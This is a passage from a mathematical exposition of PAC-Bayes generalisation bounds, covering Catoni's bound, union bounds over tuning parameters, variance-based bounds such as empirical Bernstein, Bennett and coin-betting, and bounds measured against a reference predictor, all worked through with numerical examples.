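L(ρ) ≤ C/(1 − e^(−C)) · [L_n(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(Cn)].

(Alquier prints this with a plus sign in the exponent, which makes the factor negative.) For small C the factor in front is about 1 + C/2. The gap is then roughly C·L_n(ρ)/2 plus (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(Cn), and the best C makes these two equal, at

C ≈ sqrt(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(n·L_n(ρ))).

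At that value they add up to sqrt(2·L_n(ρ)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n), which is the square-root term of the loosened PAC-Bayes-kl bound. In the running example it is 0.032, at C ≈ 0.32. The square root therefore enters Catoni's bound through the choice of C, and it still depends on the training error. The approximation is also useful in practice, because a user who can guess the training error and the KL beforehand, perhaps from an earlier dataset, can fix C close to its best value. The table shows that choosing C wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by about 0.008.

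The link to the kl bound is exact. For given q and p, the largest value over C of

−ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−C))) − C·q

is kl(q‖p), and it occurs where e^C is the odds of p divided by the odds of q. Choosing the best C for the observed training error and KL therefore gives the same number as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its ln(2√n), 0.1328 in the running example. But C was supposed to be fixed in advance.

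### The λ-bound and training

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, give a bound with a parameter that the user may choose after seeing the data. It starts from the refined Pinsker form p − q ≤ sqrt(2pc). For any λ > 0, the root is at most λp/2 + c/λ. Collecting the terms in p gives, for every ρ and every λ between 0 and 2 at once,

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (nλ(1 − λ/2)).

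This λ is on the same scale as C, and is n times smaller than the λ in the Hoeffding argument. The λ-bound follows from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound by algebra alone, so whenever the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds, the λ-bound holds for all λ. In the running example, the best λ is 0.27 and gives a certificate of 0.138. This is 0.005 more than the exact kl certificate, so there is little reason to report it. People use the λ-bound mainly to find a good posterior.

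The kl certificate is awkward to minimise because it is not convex in ρ. The λ-bound is convex in ρ for a fixed λ, and convex in λ for a fixed ρ, and both minimisers have formulas:

ρ(h) proportional to π(h)·e^(−λn·L_n(h)),

λ = 2 / (sqrt(2·L_n(ρ)/c + 1) + 1).

The user alternates between the two steps. Neither step raises the bound, so the procedure converges, but it may not reach the global minimum because the λ-bound is not jointly convex in ρ and λ. Thiemann and colleagues prove that it does reach it when, roughly, few predictors have training errors that are neither close to the best nor clearly worse. In all their experiments the bound had a single minimum in λ, even where this condition failed, and choosing λ by minimising the bound was competitive with cross-validation, the usual tuning method, which trains repeatedly on parts of the data. For a fixed C, Catoni's bound has a minimiser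 of the same exponential form, with C in place of λ.

With infinitely many predictors, the exponential formula is usually intractable because normalising it requires averaging over the whole prior. Restricting ρ to Gaussians makes the computation feasible, but the problem may no longer be convex. For neural networks, people therefore use gradient descent and accept a local minimum. At each step, the algorithm in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) draws Gaussian noise, scales it by the posterior's standard deviations, adds it to the posterior's means and follows the gradient of the bound at the resulting weights. Its objectives include the λ-bound and a bound obtained by solving the refined Pinsker inequality directly for p.

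Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the looser Pinsker form, L_n(ρ) + sqrt(c/2), partly because of its gradient. The slope of kl⁻¹ with respect to c is p(1 − p)/(p − q), which almost vanishes when p is near 1, so an optimiser that starts with a huge KL gets almost no gradient from the exact bound. The Pinsker form keeps rising past 1, so its slope is still useful there. They also replaced the 0-1 loss, which is flat almost everywhere, with a logistic loss that is never smaller than it.

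None of these substitutions invalidates the certificate, because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for every posterior. The user can train on whichever objective works and then compute the certificate with the 0-1 loss and the kl inversion.

### Parameters chosen after seeing the data

Catoni's bound holds with probability 1 − δ for each C separately, and the samples on which it fails may differ from one C to the next. If a user picks the C with the smallest result, that result is wrong whenever the bound fails for any of the C values considered. The same is true of taking the smallest of several different bounds. If twenty bounds each failed independently with probability 0.05, the smallest would be wrong 64% of the time. Bounds computed on the same sample tend to fail together, so the true figure is usually lower, but working out how much lower requires further analysis.

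The remedy is the union bound, used earlier for λ in the Hoeffding argument. We fix a list of K candidates in advance and compute each bound at δ/K. With the same 12 powers of e, divided by n to match the scale of C, the best candidate in the running example is C = 0.367. Catoni's bound then gives 0.1332, the same as the kl bound to four decimals. An evenly spaced list of 60,000 values would add ln 60,000 ≈ 11 to the complexity instead of ln 12 ≈ 2.5, which is why Alquier recommends geometric spacing.

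The shares of δ can be unequal, and the list can be infinite. To adapt the variance of the prior to the data, Dziugaite and Roy allowed the values a·e^(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a and b fixed. They gave the j-th value the share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares sum to one. Choosing the hundredth value adds about 9.7 to the complexity, or 0.0006 to the certificate in the running example. Dziugaite and Roy treated the variance as continuous during training and rounded it to a value on the list only when computing the final bound. The rounding was necessary because the bound is guaranteed only for values on the list.

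The λ-bound, Pinsker's form and the kl inversion all follow from a single inequality, so they all hold whenever it does, and a user may take the smallest without dividing δ. Adding a Catoni bound to the comparison introduces a second event that can fail, so δ has to cover both.

With 60,000 examples, skipping the union bound over C changes the certificate only in the fourth decimal place, but the difference is large on small samples. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* considers n = 30, a training error of 0.05, KL = 2 and δ = 0.1. Catoni's bound gives 0.249 at the best C, which is about 1.84. This is a valid certificate only if the user fixed C beforehand; the paper calls choosing C by minimising the bound "illegal". A union bound over five values of C would give 0.297 at best, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives 0.319.

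### Is the ln(2√n) necessary?

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound would also give 0.249 without its ln(2√n) term. If the bound were valid without that term, we could minimise over C directly, without using a list of values, and the result would still be valid. Whether the term can be dropped has been an open question since John Langford's 2002 thesis.

Known results limit how much an answer could improve the bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* proves that, for a fixed dataset, no convex function in the general PAC-Bayes theorem gives a smaller bound than Catoni's with the best C. But a single C can do badly across random datasets. In one numerical test with n = 30, the training error and KL were either 0.30 and 1 or 0.40 and 50, with equal probability. The best C is about 1.0 in the first case and 4.4 in the second, and every fixed C gave a worse average bound than the kl. A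 convex function fitted by a small neural network gave a better average bound than either. Its average was close to the kl bound's value without the ln(2√n) term, which suggests that some convex function may reach that value, at least for this distribution, but the paper does not prove this.

*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) shows that, in bounds of this type, the best function for comparing training error and risk is the convex conjugate of the logarithm of the exponential moment. For coin flips this conjugate is kl, as the maximisation over C above shows. The result confirms that the existing bounds for bounded losses are optimal up to the logarithmic term.

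*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) instead uses a different proof, which derives a bound from the winnings of a gambler who bets on the successive losses. The result is tighter than Maurer's bound and holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so a user may keep collecting data and stop at any point. When relaxed to the kl form, it matches Maurer's bound up to a constant inside the logarithm, so the logarithmic term remains. In the example with 30 data points, ln(2√n) adds 0.07 to the bound, so it is worth fixing a sensible C in advance.

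## Replacing the training error with the variance of the loss

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound treats every loss as if it were either 0 or 1, which gives the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have for a given mean. But a regression model that is off by about the same amount on every example can have a high risk and almost no variance in its loss. Bounds based on Bernstein's inequality use the actual variance, so they can be much tighter for real-valued losses, but they are no tighter for the 0-1 loss.

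### Bernstein's inequality

For a fixed predictor h, let D = L(h) − ℓ(h, Z) be the amount by which its loss on one example falls below its risk. D has mean zero and is at most 1, and its mean square is the variance of the loss, V(h). As in the Hoeffding argument, we need a limit on the average of e^(γD) for some γ > 0. (This γ applies to a single example, like C in Catoni's bound.) For any x ≤ 1,

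e^x ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x².

Set x = γD with γ ≤ 1 and take the average. The linear term vanishes because D has mean zero, which leaves

E[e^(γD)] ≤ 1 + (e − 2)γ²V(h) ≤ e^((e − 2)γ²V(h)).

Hoeffding's lemma has γ²/8 in the exponent for every predictor, whereas this exponent shrinks with the variance. Seldin compares the series for e^x with a geometric series and gets the exponent γ²V(h)/(2(1 − γ/3)) for γ < 3, which is smaller when γ is small. Choosing the best γ then gives Bernstein's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

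L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + sqrt(2V(h)·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 0.0050 for every predictor. Bernstein's inequality gives a gap of 0.0030 for a 0-1 loss with risk 0.10, and 0.0005 for a real-valued loss with a standard deviation of 0.05.

### A PAC-Bayes bound with a known variance

Seldin and four co-authors extended this argument to all posteriors in 2012. The function in the change-of-measure inequality is now

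f(h) = n·[γ(L(h) − L_n(h)) − (e − 2)γ²V(h)].

Its exponential moment is at most 1 for every h, by the calculation above. Write V(ρ) for the average of V(h) over ρ. For a fixed γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + (e − 2)γ·V(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(γn).

The best γ balances the variance term against the complexity term and gives a gap of 2·sqrt((e − 2)·V(ρ)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n). That γ depends on ρ, so the proof again uses a geometric list of candidates and a union bound. If each candidate is c₁ times the previous one, using the nearest candidate raises the factor 2 to at most 1 + c₁. When the best γ is above 1, the bound uses γ = 1. The variance term is then smaller than the complexity term, so the gap is at most twice the complexity divided by n.

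### Bounding the variance from the sample

V(h) depends on the unknown data distribution, so the user has to estimate it. The natural estimate is the sample variance

s²(h) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_i (ℓ(h, Z_i) − L_n(h))².

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds s(h) by at most sqrt(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Their proof uses the fact that replacing one loss can lower n·s²(h) by at most 1, and that the squares of these possible drops add up to little more than n·s²(h) itself. When the variance is small, the sample variance is therefore a precise estimate of it. Substituting this limit into Bernstein's inequality, with δ/2 for each of the two statements, gives the empirical Bernstein inequality:

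L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + sqrt(2s²(h)·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality and 2 from the error in estimating the standard deviation. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had proved a similar result in 2007 with slightly worse constants. The two-step method is still standard. For example, *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) uses it for random operators, which generalise random matrices.

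In 2013 Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, carried out both steps for all posteriors at once. Their result requires independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a prior fixed in advance. Let s²(ρ) be the average of s²(h) over ρ, and choose constants c₁ and c₂ above 1. The two complexities are

K₁ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2ν₁/δ) and K₂ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2ν₂/δ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the sizes of the two lists of candidates:

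ν₁ = ⌈ln(sqrt((e − 2)n/(4·ln(2/δ)))) / ln c₁⌉ + 1,

ν₂ = ⌈ln(½·sqrt((n − 1)/ln(2/δ) + 1) + ½) / ln c₂⌉.

The user first computes an upper limit on the variance,

U(ρ) = s²(ρ) + (1 + c₂)·sqrt(s²(ρ)·K₂/(2(n − 1))) + 2c₂·K₂/(n − 1),

and replaces it with 1/4 if it is larger than that. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with K₁ ≤ (e − 2)·U(ρ)·n then satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + (1 + c₁)·sqrt((e − 2)·U(ρ)·K₁/n),

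and every other posterior satisfies L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + 2K₁/n.

Tolstikhin and Seldin set both constants to 1.15. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, each list then has 30 candidates. The list length and the confidence parameter together add only 7.1 to the KL. If the user estimates s²(ρ) by drawing predictors from ρ, the estimate needs a correction for sampling error, as does an estimate of L_n(ρ) made the same way.

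The notation and names can cause confusion. Tolstikhin and Seldin write V_n for the sample variance, which is a different quantity from the V_n of Mhammedi and colleagues. Alquier calls the loosened PAC-Bayes-kl bound "Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound", though Tolstikhin and Seldin credit it to McAllester. Alquier leaves out their variance bound.

### When the variance is much smaller than the mean

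Suppose a real-valued loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05 on the training set for every predictor in the posterior. The variance is 0.0025, which is 0.5% of the mean. Replacing the mean with the variance under the square root multiplies the term by sqrt(0.005), which reduces it to about 7% of its size. With n = 60,000 and KL = 300, it falls from 0.072 to 0.005. The exact kl bound is tighter than its loosened form and has a gap of 0.051, so the possible saving over the exact bound is a factor of ten rather than fourteen.

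Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound achieves only part of this saving. Its limit on the variance is

U(ρ) = 0.0025 + 0.0054 + 0.0118 = 0.0197,

about eight times the sample variance, and the resulting gap is 0.018. The largest contribution, 0.0118, is the last term of U(ρ), which depends on the KL and n but not on the variance. Tolstikhin and Seldin name reducing this term as a direction for future work. More data also shrinks it. With six million examples and the same KL, the gap is 0.0007, compared with 0.0051 for the kl bound.

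As a rule of thumb, Tolstikhin and Seldin expect a gain when s²(ρ) is below about 0.7·L_n(ρ), except on very small samples. The 0.7 is 1/(2(e − 2)), which comes from comparing the square-root terms of their bound and the loosened kl bound with c₁ close to 1. They also computed the ratio of their bound's gap to the exact kl bound's gap over a range of training errors and variances, with KL = 18 and n = 1,000 or 4,000. It ranged from slightly above 0.3 to slightly above 2.5. As n grows, the largest ratio falls towards 1.2, and the smallest can get arbitrarily close to zero.

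Their experiments used linear regression with the absolute error as the loss. The prior was uniform on a ball of radius 0.5 in weight space, and the posterior was uniform on a ball of radius 0.05 around the trained weights. On synthetic data, the true relationship was an S-shaped curve with little noise, which a linear model cannot fit. This mismatch produced losses with a medium to high mean and a small variance. The variance bound was tighter than the kl bound except for samples smaller than about 1,000. The results on three public datasets, from a five-fold split into training and test data, were:

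| dataset | examples | training loss | PAC-Bayes-kl | Tolstikhin and Seldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Parkinson's telemonitoring | 5,875 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 0.110 | 0.242 | 0.264 |

The test losses were within 0.001 of the training losses, so both bounds were far from tight. The variance bound reduced the gap by about a fifth on the two larger datasets and increased it by about a sixth on the smallest.

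Larger gains are possible when the variance has a known theoretical limit, because the second step is then unnecessary. Tolstikhin and Seldin cite earlier work on importance-weighted sampling, which reweights observations to correct for how often each kind was sampled. In that work, using such a limit improved on the kl bound by an order of magnitude.

A variance-based bound also loses its advantage if a later step replaces the variance with a multiple of the mean loss. In *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how a small language model learns from solutions written by a larger one. They use the negative log-probability of the larger model's solution as the loss and assume that this loss lies between 0 and a constant τ. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound with the sample variance under the square root, then replace the variance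 with τ times the training loss, which is at least as large. The resulting bound again has the training loss under the root.

They take this step because they can bound the training loss by an expression that contains the number of solution patterns available to the larger model, and they want that number to appear in the generalisation bound. But the step can make the generalisation bound looser. One of their small models had an average training loss of 0.30 per token. If τ were 5 and the standard deviation across examples were 0.2, the variance would be 0.04 and τ times the training loss would be 1.5, so the square-root term would be about six times larger than necessary. The bound's last term also contains an unspecified constant, so the bound describes a trade-off but does not give a numerical guarantee.

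### Bennett's inequality

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, improve the known-variance step. The quadratic limit on e^x in the Bernstein argument is exact only at x = 0 and x = 1. Bennett's inequality keeps the exponential function, which gives

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + ((e^γ − γ − 1)/γ)·V(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(γn)

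for any fixed γ > 0. The coefficient of the variance was (e − 2)γ before, or about 0.72γ. It is now close to 0.5γ for small γ and rises to 0.72γ at γ = 1, so the new bound is never looser than the old one. For small γ it reduces the gap by up to 17%.

The new bound also allows γ above 1, which helps when the variance is very small. In the real-valued example, if the true variance were known to be 0.0025, the best γ would be about 1.3 and would give a gap of 0.0065, compared with 0.0068 at γ = 1, the largest value the 2012 bound allows.

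The variance still has to come from the sample. For this, Wu and colleagues use an intermediate inequality of Tolstikhin and Seldin's, which has the same form as the λ-bound. Ignoring a factor of n/(n − 1), it is

V(ρ) ≤ s²(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(nλ(1 − λ/2)).

Unlike the λ-bound, this bound holds only for a λ fixed in advance, so choosing both parameters after seeing the data requires a union bound over all pairs of candidates. With ten candidates for each parameter, including one close to the best value, the gap in the real-valued example is 0.014 instead of 0.018.

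Wu and colleagues needed this inequality to analyse pairs of predictors in majority votes. For each pair, they subtract a constant from both 0-1 losses and multiply the results, which gives a loss with three possible values. On datasets of 3,000 to 70,000 examples, their Bennett-based bound for random forests was consistently looser than an earlier bound that did not use the variance, mainly because of the union bounds. However, minimising the Bennett-based bound to choose the vote's weights often made the vote more accurate.

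Mhammedi and colleagues avoid the second step because their un-expected Bernstein inequality uses the observed squared losses directly, as *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) notes.

### A simpler proof by coin-betting

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* also uses its gambling argument to derive a variance bound in a single step. For a predictor h, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction λ of the current wealth on whether the next loss will be above or below L(h). After n examples, the wealth is the product of the factors 1 + λ(ℓ(h, Z_i) − L(h)). Each loss has mean L(h), so the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for fair games, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

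The best λ depends on the losses, but a known betting strategy ends with at least the wealth of the best fixed λ divided by about sqrt(πn). Combining this with the change-of-measure inequality gives, for all posteriors and all sample sizes at once,

E_ρ[max over λ of Σ_i ln(1 + λ(ℓ(h, Z_i) − L(h)))] ≤ G,

where G is approximately KL(ρ‖π) + ½·ln(πn) + ln(1/δ), and λ ranges over the bets that cannot make the wealth negative. If L(h) is far above the observed losses, a gambler who bet on low losses would have become very rich. The inequality rules out such values of L(h).

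Relaxing the logarithm gives an explicit bound of the empirical Bernstein kind. If G < n/2, then

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + (sqrt(2n·s²(ρ)·G) + 2G)/(n − 2G),

where s²(ρ) now has n in its denominator instead of n − 1. This matches Tolstikhin and Seldin's result up to constants, with a much shorter proof and no separate bound on the variance. In the real-valued example the gap is 0.016.

Unlike Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, this bound is not limited to one fixed n. It also follows from the same inequality as the coin-betting version of the kl bound, so a user can report the smaller of the two without dividing δ between them.

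Solving the original inequality numerically gives an even tighter bound. Suppose that every predictor in the posterior has a loss of 0.45 on half of the training examples and 0.55 on the other half. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.05, as before, but the gap is only 0.0051, which is the full tenfold reduction from the kl bound that we might have expected from the variance. In the paper's synthetic tests, with sample sizes from 2 to 32,768, the numerical solution was consistently tighter than both Maurer's bound and Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound.

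The bound is hard to compute because it depends on the whole list of losses of each predictor, and no formula gives the posterior that minimises it. For a continuous posterior, the paper proposes an algorithm that samples predictors, but the algorithm's guarantee multiplies G by e ≈ 2.7. In the example, this raises the gap to about 0.0094, before a further correction for sampling error. The paper suggests n² as a reasonable number of sampled predictors, which is 3.6 billion for n = 60,000.

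### Why the 0-1 loss gains nothing

For the 0-1 loss, the sample variance of a predictor is L_n(h)(1 − L_n(h)), apart from a factor of n/(n − 1). At a training error of 0.10, the variance is 0.09. Using the variance under the root instead of the training error multiplies the square-root term by sqrt(0.9), which reduces it by about 5%, from 0.032 to 0.030. In Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, two increases outweigh this reduction. The factor √2 becomes (1 + c₁)·sqrt(e − 2) ≈ 1.82, which is 29% larger, and the limit U(ρ) is 0.134 instead of 0.09, which adds another 22%.

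The table gives the largest gap L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) that each bound allows, with n = 60,000, KL = 300 and δ = 0.05. The first column of numbers is for the real-valued example, with losses of 0.45 and 0.55, and the second is for the running example.

| bound | real-valued loss, mean 0.5 | 0-1 loss, training error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.018 | 0.048 |
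| PAC-Bayes-Bennett, ten candidates per parameter | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Coin-betting, explicit form | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Coin-betting, solved numerically | 0.005 | 0.033 |

A higher training error does not help either. At L_n = 0.40 the variance is 0.24, or 0.6 times the mean. This satisfies Tolstikhin and Seldin's rule of thumb, but that rule refers to the loosened kl bound, and the exact kl bound already accounts for the factor 1 − L_n.

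Better constants could not change this much. If the true risk in the running example were 0.133, the true variance would be 0.115, so a valid upper bound on the variance has to allow for that value even though the sample variance is 0.09. Under the 0-1 loss, bounding the variance is equivalent to bounding the risk. Each predictor's sample variance is also a function of its training error, so it adds no information. The earlier example with about 10^130 equally good predictors therefore still applies, and no bound based on these quantities can go much below 0.132.

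## Measuring the loss against a reference predictor

The limit of about 0.132 in the running example comes from predictors that err independently. Predictors from the same learning algorithm usually fail on many of the same examples, such as those with wrong labels, but the training error and the KL do not measure this overlap. Mhammedi and colleagues measure it by comparing the posterior's loss on each example with that of a reference predictor trained on other data.

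### Predictors that err on the same examples

Take again a learner that picks the best of M predictors on n = 60,000 examples. Suppose now that 9.5% of all examples have wrong labels and that every predictor errs on all of these. Each predictor also errs on a further 0.5% of examples, independently of the others, so each still has a risk of 0.10.

The share of wrong labels in the sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.0012, but it is the same for every predictor, so selection depends only on their individual mistakes. The variance of these mistakes is about 0.005 instead of 0.09. By the earlier approximation, the selected predictor looks better than it is by about sqrt(2 · 0.005 · ln M / n). For M = 1,000 this is 0.0011, compared with 0.0046 for independent predictors. With 10^130 predictors the approximation fails because the selected predictor makes almost no individual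 mistakes on the sample. It then looks better than it is by 0.005, compared with nearly 0.03 for independent predictors.

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound makes no distinction between the two cases. To benefit from the overlap, fix one predictor h* before seeing the data and split the risk of every other predictor into two parts:

L(h) = [L(h) − L(h*)] + L(h*).

The bracket is the mean of the excess loss, ℓ(h, Z) − ℓ(h*, Z). For the 0-1 loss, the excess loss is 1 if only h errs, −1 if only h* errs, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The wrongly labelled examples therefore drop out. What remains has a mean square of about 0.01, the share of examples on which exactly one of the two predictors errs. (Many authors reserve the word "excess" for a comparison with the best predictor available. Here the reference can be any predictor.)

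A learner can overfit to chance variation only through the excess losses, so only the noise in those losses is multiplied by the KL. Because h* is a single predictor fixed in advance, its risk can be bounded without a KL term, and the noise that all predictors share is counted only once. With KL = 300 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term for the excess losses is sqrt(2 · 0.01 · 303 / 60,000) ≈ 0.010, and Bernstein's inequality adds 0.003 for h*. The total of 0.013 is well under half of the kl bound's 0.033, but it leaves out some smaller terms and assumes that a good reference is already available.

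### The un-expected Bernstein lemma

The kl bound is poorly suited to excess losses. They lie between −1 and 1, so the user has to rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, which turns an excess loss of 0 into 1/2. Biggs and Guedj (2022) point out in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds by Leveraging Example Difficulty* that the kl bound then allows for the variance of a fair coin. Bernstein's inequality does better, but it contains the expected square of the variable, which the user can't observe. Mhammedi and colleagues use a version with the observed square instead.

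Let X be a random variable that is at most 1, and let η be any number between 0 and 1. Then

E[e^(η(E[X] − X − c_η·X²))] ≤ 1, where c_η = (−ln(1 − η) − η)/η.

The name "un-expected" refers to the X², which stands outside its expectation. For small η, c_η is close to η/2.

Biggs and Guedj give a short proof (with the sign of c_η misprinted). It uses the function

f(t) = (−ln(1 − t) − t)/t²,

which increases with t for all t below 1, because it equals the integral of s/(1 − ts) over s from 0 to 1. If x ≤ 1, then ηx ≤ η and therefore f(ηx) ≤ f(η). Multiplying by η²x² gives

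−ln(1 − ηx) − ηx ≤ η·c_η·x²,

which is the same as

e^(−ηx − η·c_η·x²) ≤ 1 − ηx.

Replacing x with X and averaging both sides turns the right-hand side into 1 − ηE[X], which is at most e^(−ηE[X]). Multiplying both sides by e^(ηE[X]) proves the lemma. Mhammedi and colleagues credit the main inequality to earlier work by Fan, Grama and Liu.

They also prove that the constant is tight: for a given η, no constant smaller than c_η works for every X that is at most 1. To see why, let X be 1 with a tiny probability ε and 0 otherwise. With some constant c in place of c_η, the average in the lemma is approximately

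1 + ε(η − 1 + e^(−η(1 + c))),

and this exceeds 1 whenever c is below c_η. The critical case is thus a posterior that errs on a few examples where the reference is right. If X is instead −1 with a tiny probability, because only the reference errs, a constant of 0.19 is enough at η = 1/2, whereas c_η is 0.39. The lemma therefore charges too much for such examples, and tightness for the worst distribution does not make the resulting bound the best one for a given dataset.

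The lemma requires only an upper limit on X, so it applies to excess losses without rescaling. When applied directly to the 0-1 loss, it only reproduces the simplified version of Catoni's bound, with η = 1 − e^(−C), because the 0-1 loss equals its own square. In the running example that bound is at best 0.135, slightly worse than the kl bound. Any improvement therefore has to come from measuring the loss against a reference predictor.

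### Splitting the data in two halves

The reference must predict well, so it has to be learned from data. It must also be independent of the examples used to compare it with the posterior ρ. Mhammedi and colleagues meet both requirements by splitting the sample into halves S₁ and S₂. They train a reference h₁ on S₁ and compare it with ρ on S₂, then train h₂ on S₂ and compare it with ρ on S₁. Each example is used once to train a reference and once to make a comparison, and ρ may depend on the full sample.

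Three quantities enter the bound. The average squared excess loss is

V_n = (1/n) · E_ρ[ Σ_{i in S₁} (ℓ(h, Z_i) − ℓ(h₂, Z_i))² + Σ_{i in S₂} (ℓ(h, Z_i) − ℓ(h₁, Z_i))² ].

The average squared loss of the references on the half they have not seen is

V'_n = (1/n) · [ Σ_{i in S₁} ℓ(h₂, Z_i)² + Σ_{i in S₂} ℓ(h₁, Z_i)² ].

For the 0-1 loss, V'_n is simply the average test error of the two references. The complexity is a sum of two divergences,

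COMP = KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂),

where π₁ is the prior for the comparison on S₂ and π₂ the prior for the comparison on S₁. The two priors may be the same distribution, fixed in advance. They may also be informed priors, with π₁ learned from S₁ and π₂ from S₂, which usually makes both divergences much smaller.

For a loss between 0 and 1 and a list of K candidate values for η and ν, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

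L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + min over η of [c_η·V_n + (COMP + 2·ln(K/δ))/(ηn)] + min over ν of [c_ν·V'_n + ln(K/δ)/(νn)].

The proof applies the lemma to the excess loss of one predictor h on one example of S₂. Given S₁, the reference h₁ is fixed and the examples of S₂ are independent, so the exponential moments multiply. The change-of-measure inequality then extends the statement to all posteriors and adds a KL(ρ‖π₁) term. The same argument works on S₁ with h₂ and π₂. The exponential moments from the two halves cannot be multiplied together, because the reference for each half is trained on the other half and the results are therefore dependent. They can be averaged if the exponent is halved, which is why ln(K/δ) has a factor of 2 in the first bracket. This bounds the posterior's risk minus the average risk of the two references. The last bracket, which contains no KL, comes from applying the lemma to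 the references' own losses.

Mhammedi and colleagues use the values 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 2^(−K) for η, where K is log₂(½·sqrt(n/ln(1/δ))) rounded up. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives seven values. If the best η is small, the first bracket is close to sqrt(2·V_n·COMP/n), so V_n replaces the training error under the square root.

Computing the bound requires three training runs, one each on S₁, S₂ and the full sample. The user then estimates L_n(ρ) and V_n by sampling from ρ and applies the usual correction for sampling error.

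### What V_n measures

For the 0-1 loss, V_n is the share of examples on which exactly one of two predictors is right: the one drawn from ρ or the reference from the other half. It is small if training on half of the data leads to nearly the same mistakes as training on all of it, and if the posterior's noise changes few predictions. V_n therefore measures the stability of the learning algorithm. It is computed from the data, whereas older stability-based bounds often need a theoretical worst-case limit on how much the loss could change if one training example changed.

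The training error can be large while V_n is close to 0. Mhammedi and colleagues generated data in which noise flipped a tenth of the positive labels to negative. No linear classifier can predict which labels will be flipped. When the sample is large, classifiers trained on either half or on all of it are nearly identical, so they err on the same noisy examples and the excess loss on those examples is 0. V_n is constructed much like a two-fold cross-validation error, but it is small whenever the losses are similar, even if they are large.

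V_n can also be larger than the training error. If the posterior and the references each err on 10% of examples, independently of each other, V_n is 2 · 0.10 · 0.90 = 0.18. The average excess loss is zero in this case, but that does not reduce V_n. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* stresses that fast rates cannot be achieved when excess losses of −1 and 1 merely cancel out.

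### The running example

Suppose that the same prior serves both halves, so that COMP = 600. Let V_n = 0.01, as in the example with shared mistakes, and let each reference have a test error of 0.10. The best η is 1/2, the largest value in the list. The first bracket is

0.386 · 0.01 + (600 + 9.9)/30,000 = 0.0039 + 0.0203 = 0.0242.

The best ν is 1/32, and the last bracket is 0.0042. The certificate is 0.128, compared with 0.133 for the kl bound.

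The theorem's printed proof has a gap that affects the last bracket. The proof halves the exponent for the excess losses because they depend on each other, but it does not do so for the test errors of h₁ and h₂, which also depend on each other. Suppose each half is a single random digit, and a predictor trained on one digit errs on another exactly when the two sum to 0 or 10. Every predictor then has a risk of 0.1, but h₁ and h₂ always err together. The proof takes the exponential moment to be at most 1, but in this example it is 1.02 at ν = 1/2. The proof also adds up the brackets using a rule it proves only for fixed η and ν.

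A user can avoid both problems by treating the parts separately. Half of δ goes to the excess losses, and a quarter goes to each reference, whose risk the kl inequality for a single predictor bounds using the 30,000 examples of the other half. The certificate rises only slightly, to 0.129. The table shows how both versions depend on V_n:

| V_n | theorem as printed | references bounded separately |
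|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| 0.05 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| 0.18 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

The advantage over the kl bound disappears once V_n exceeds 0.022, or 0.020 with separate bounds. So the advantage remains only if the posterior and the references differ on at most about one example in fifty.

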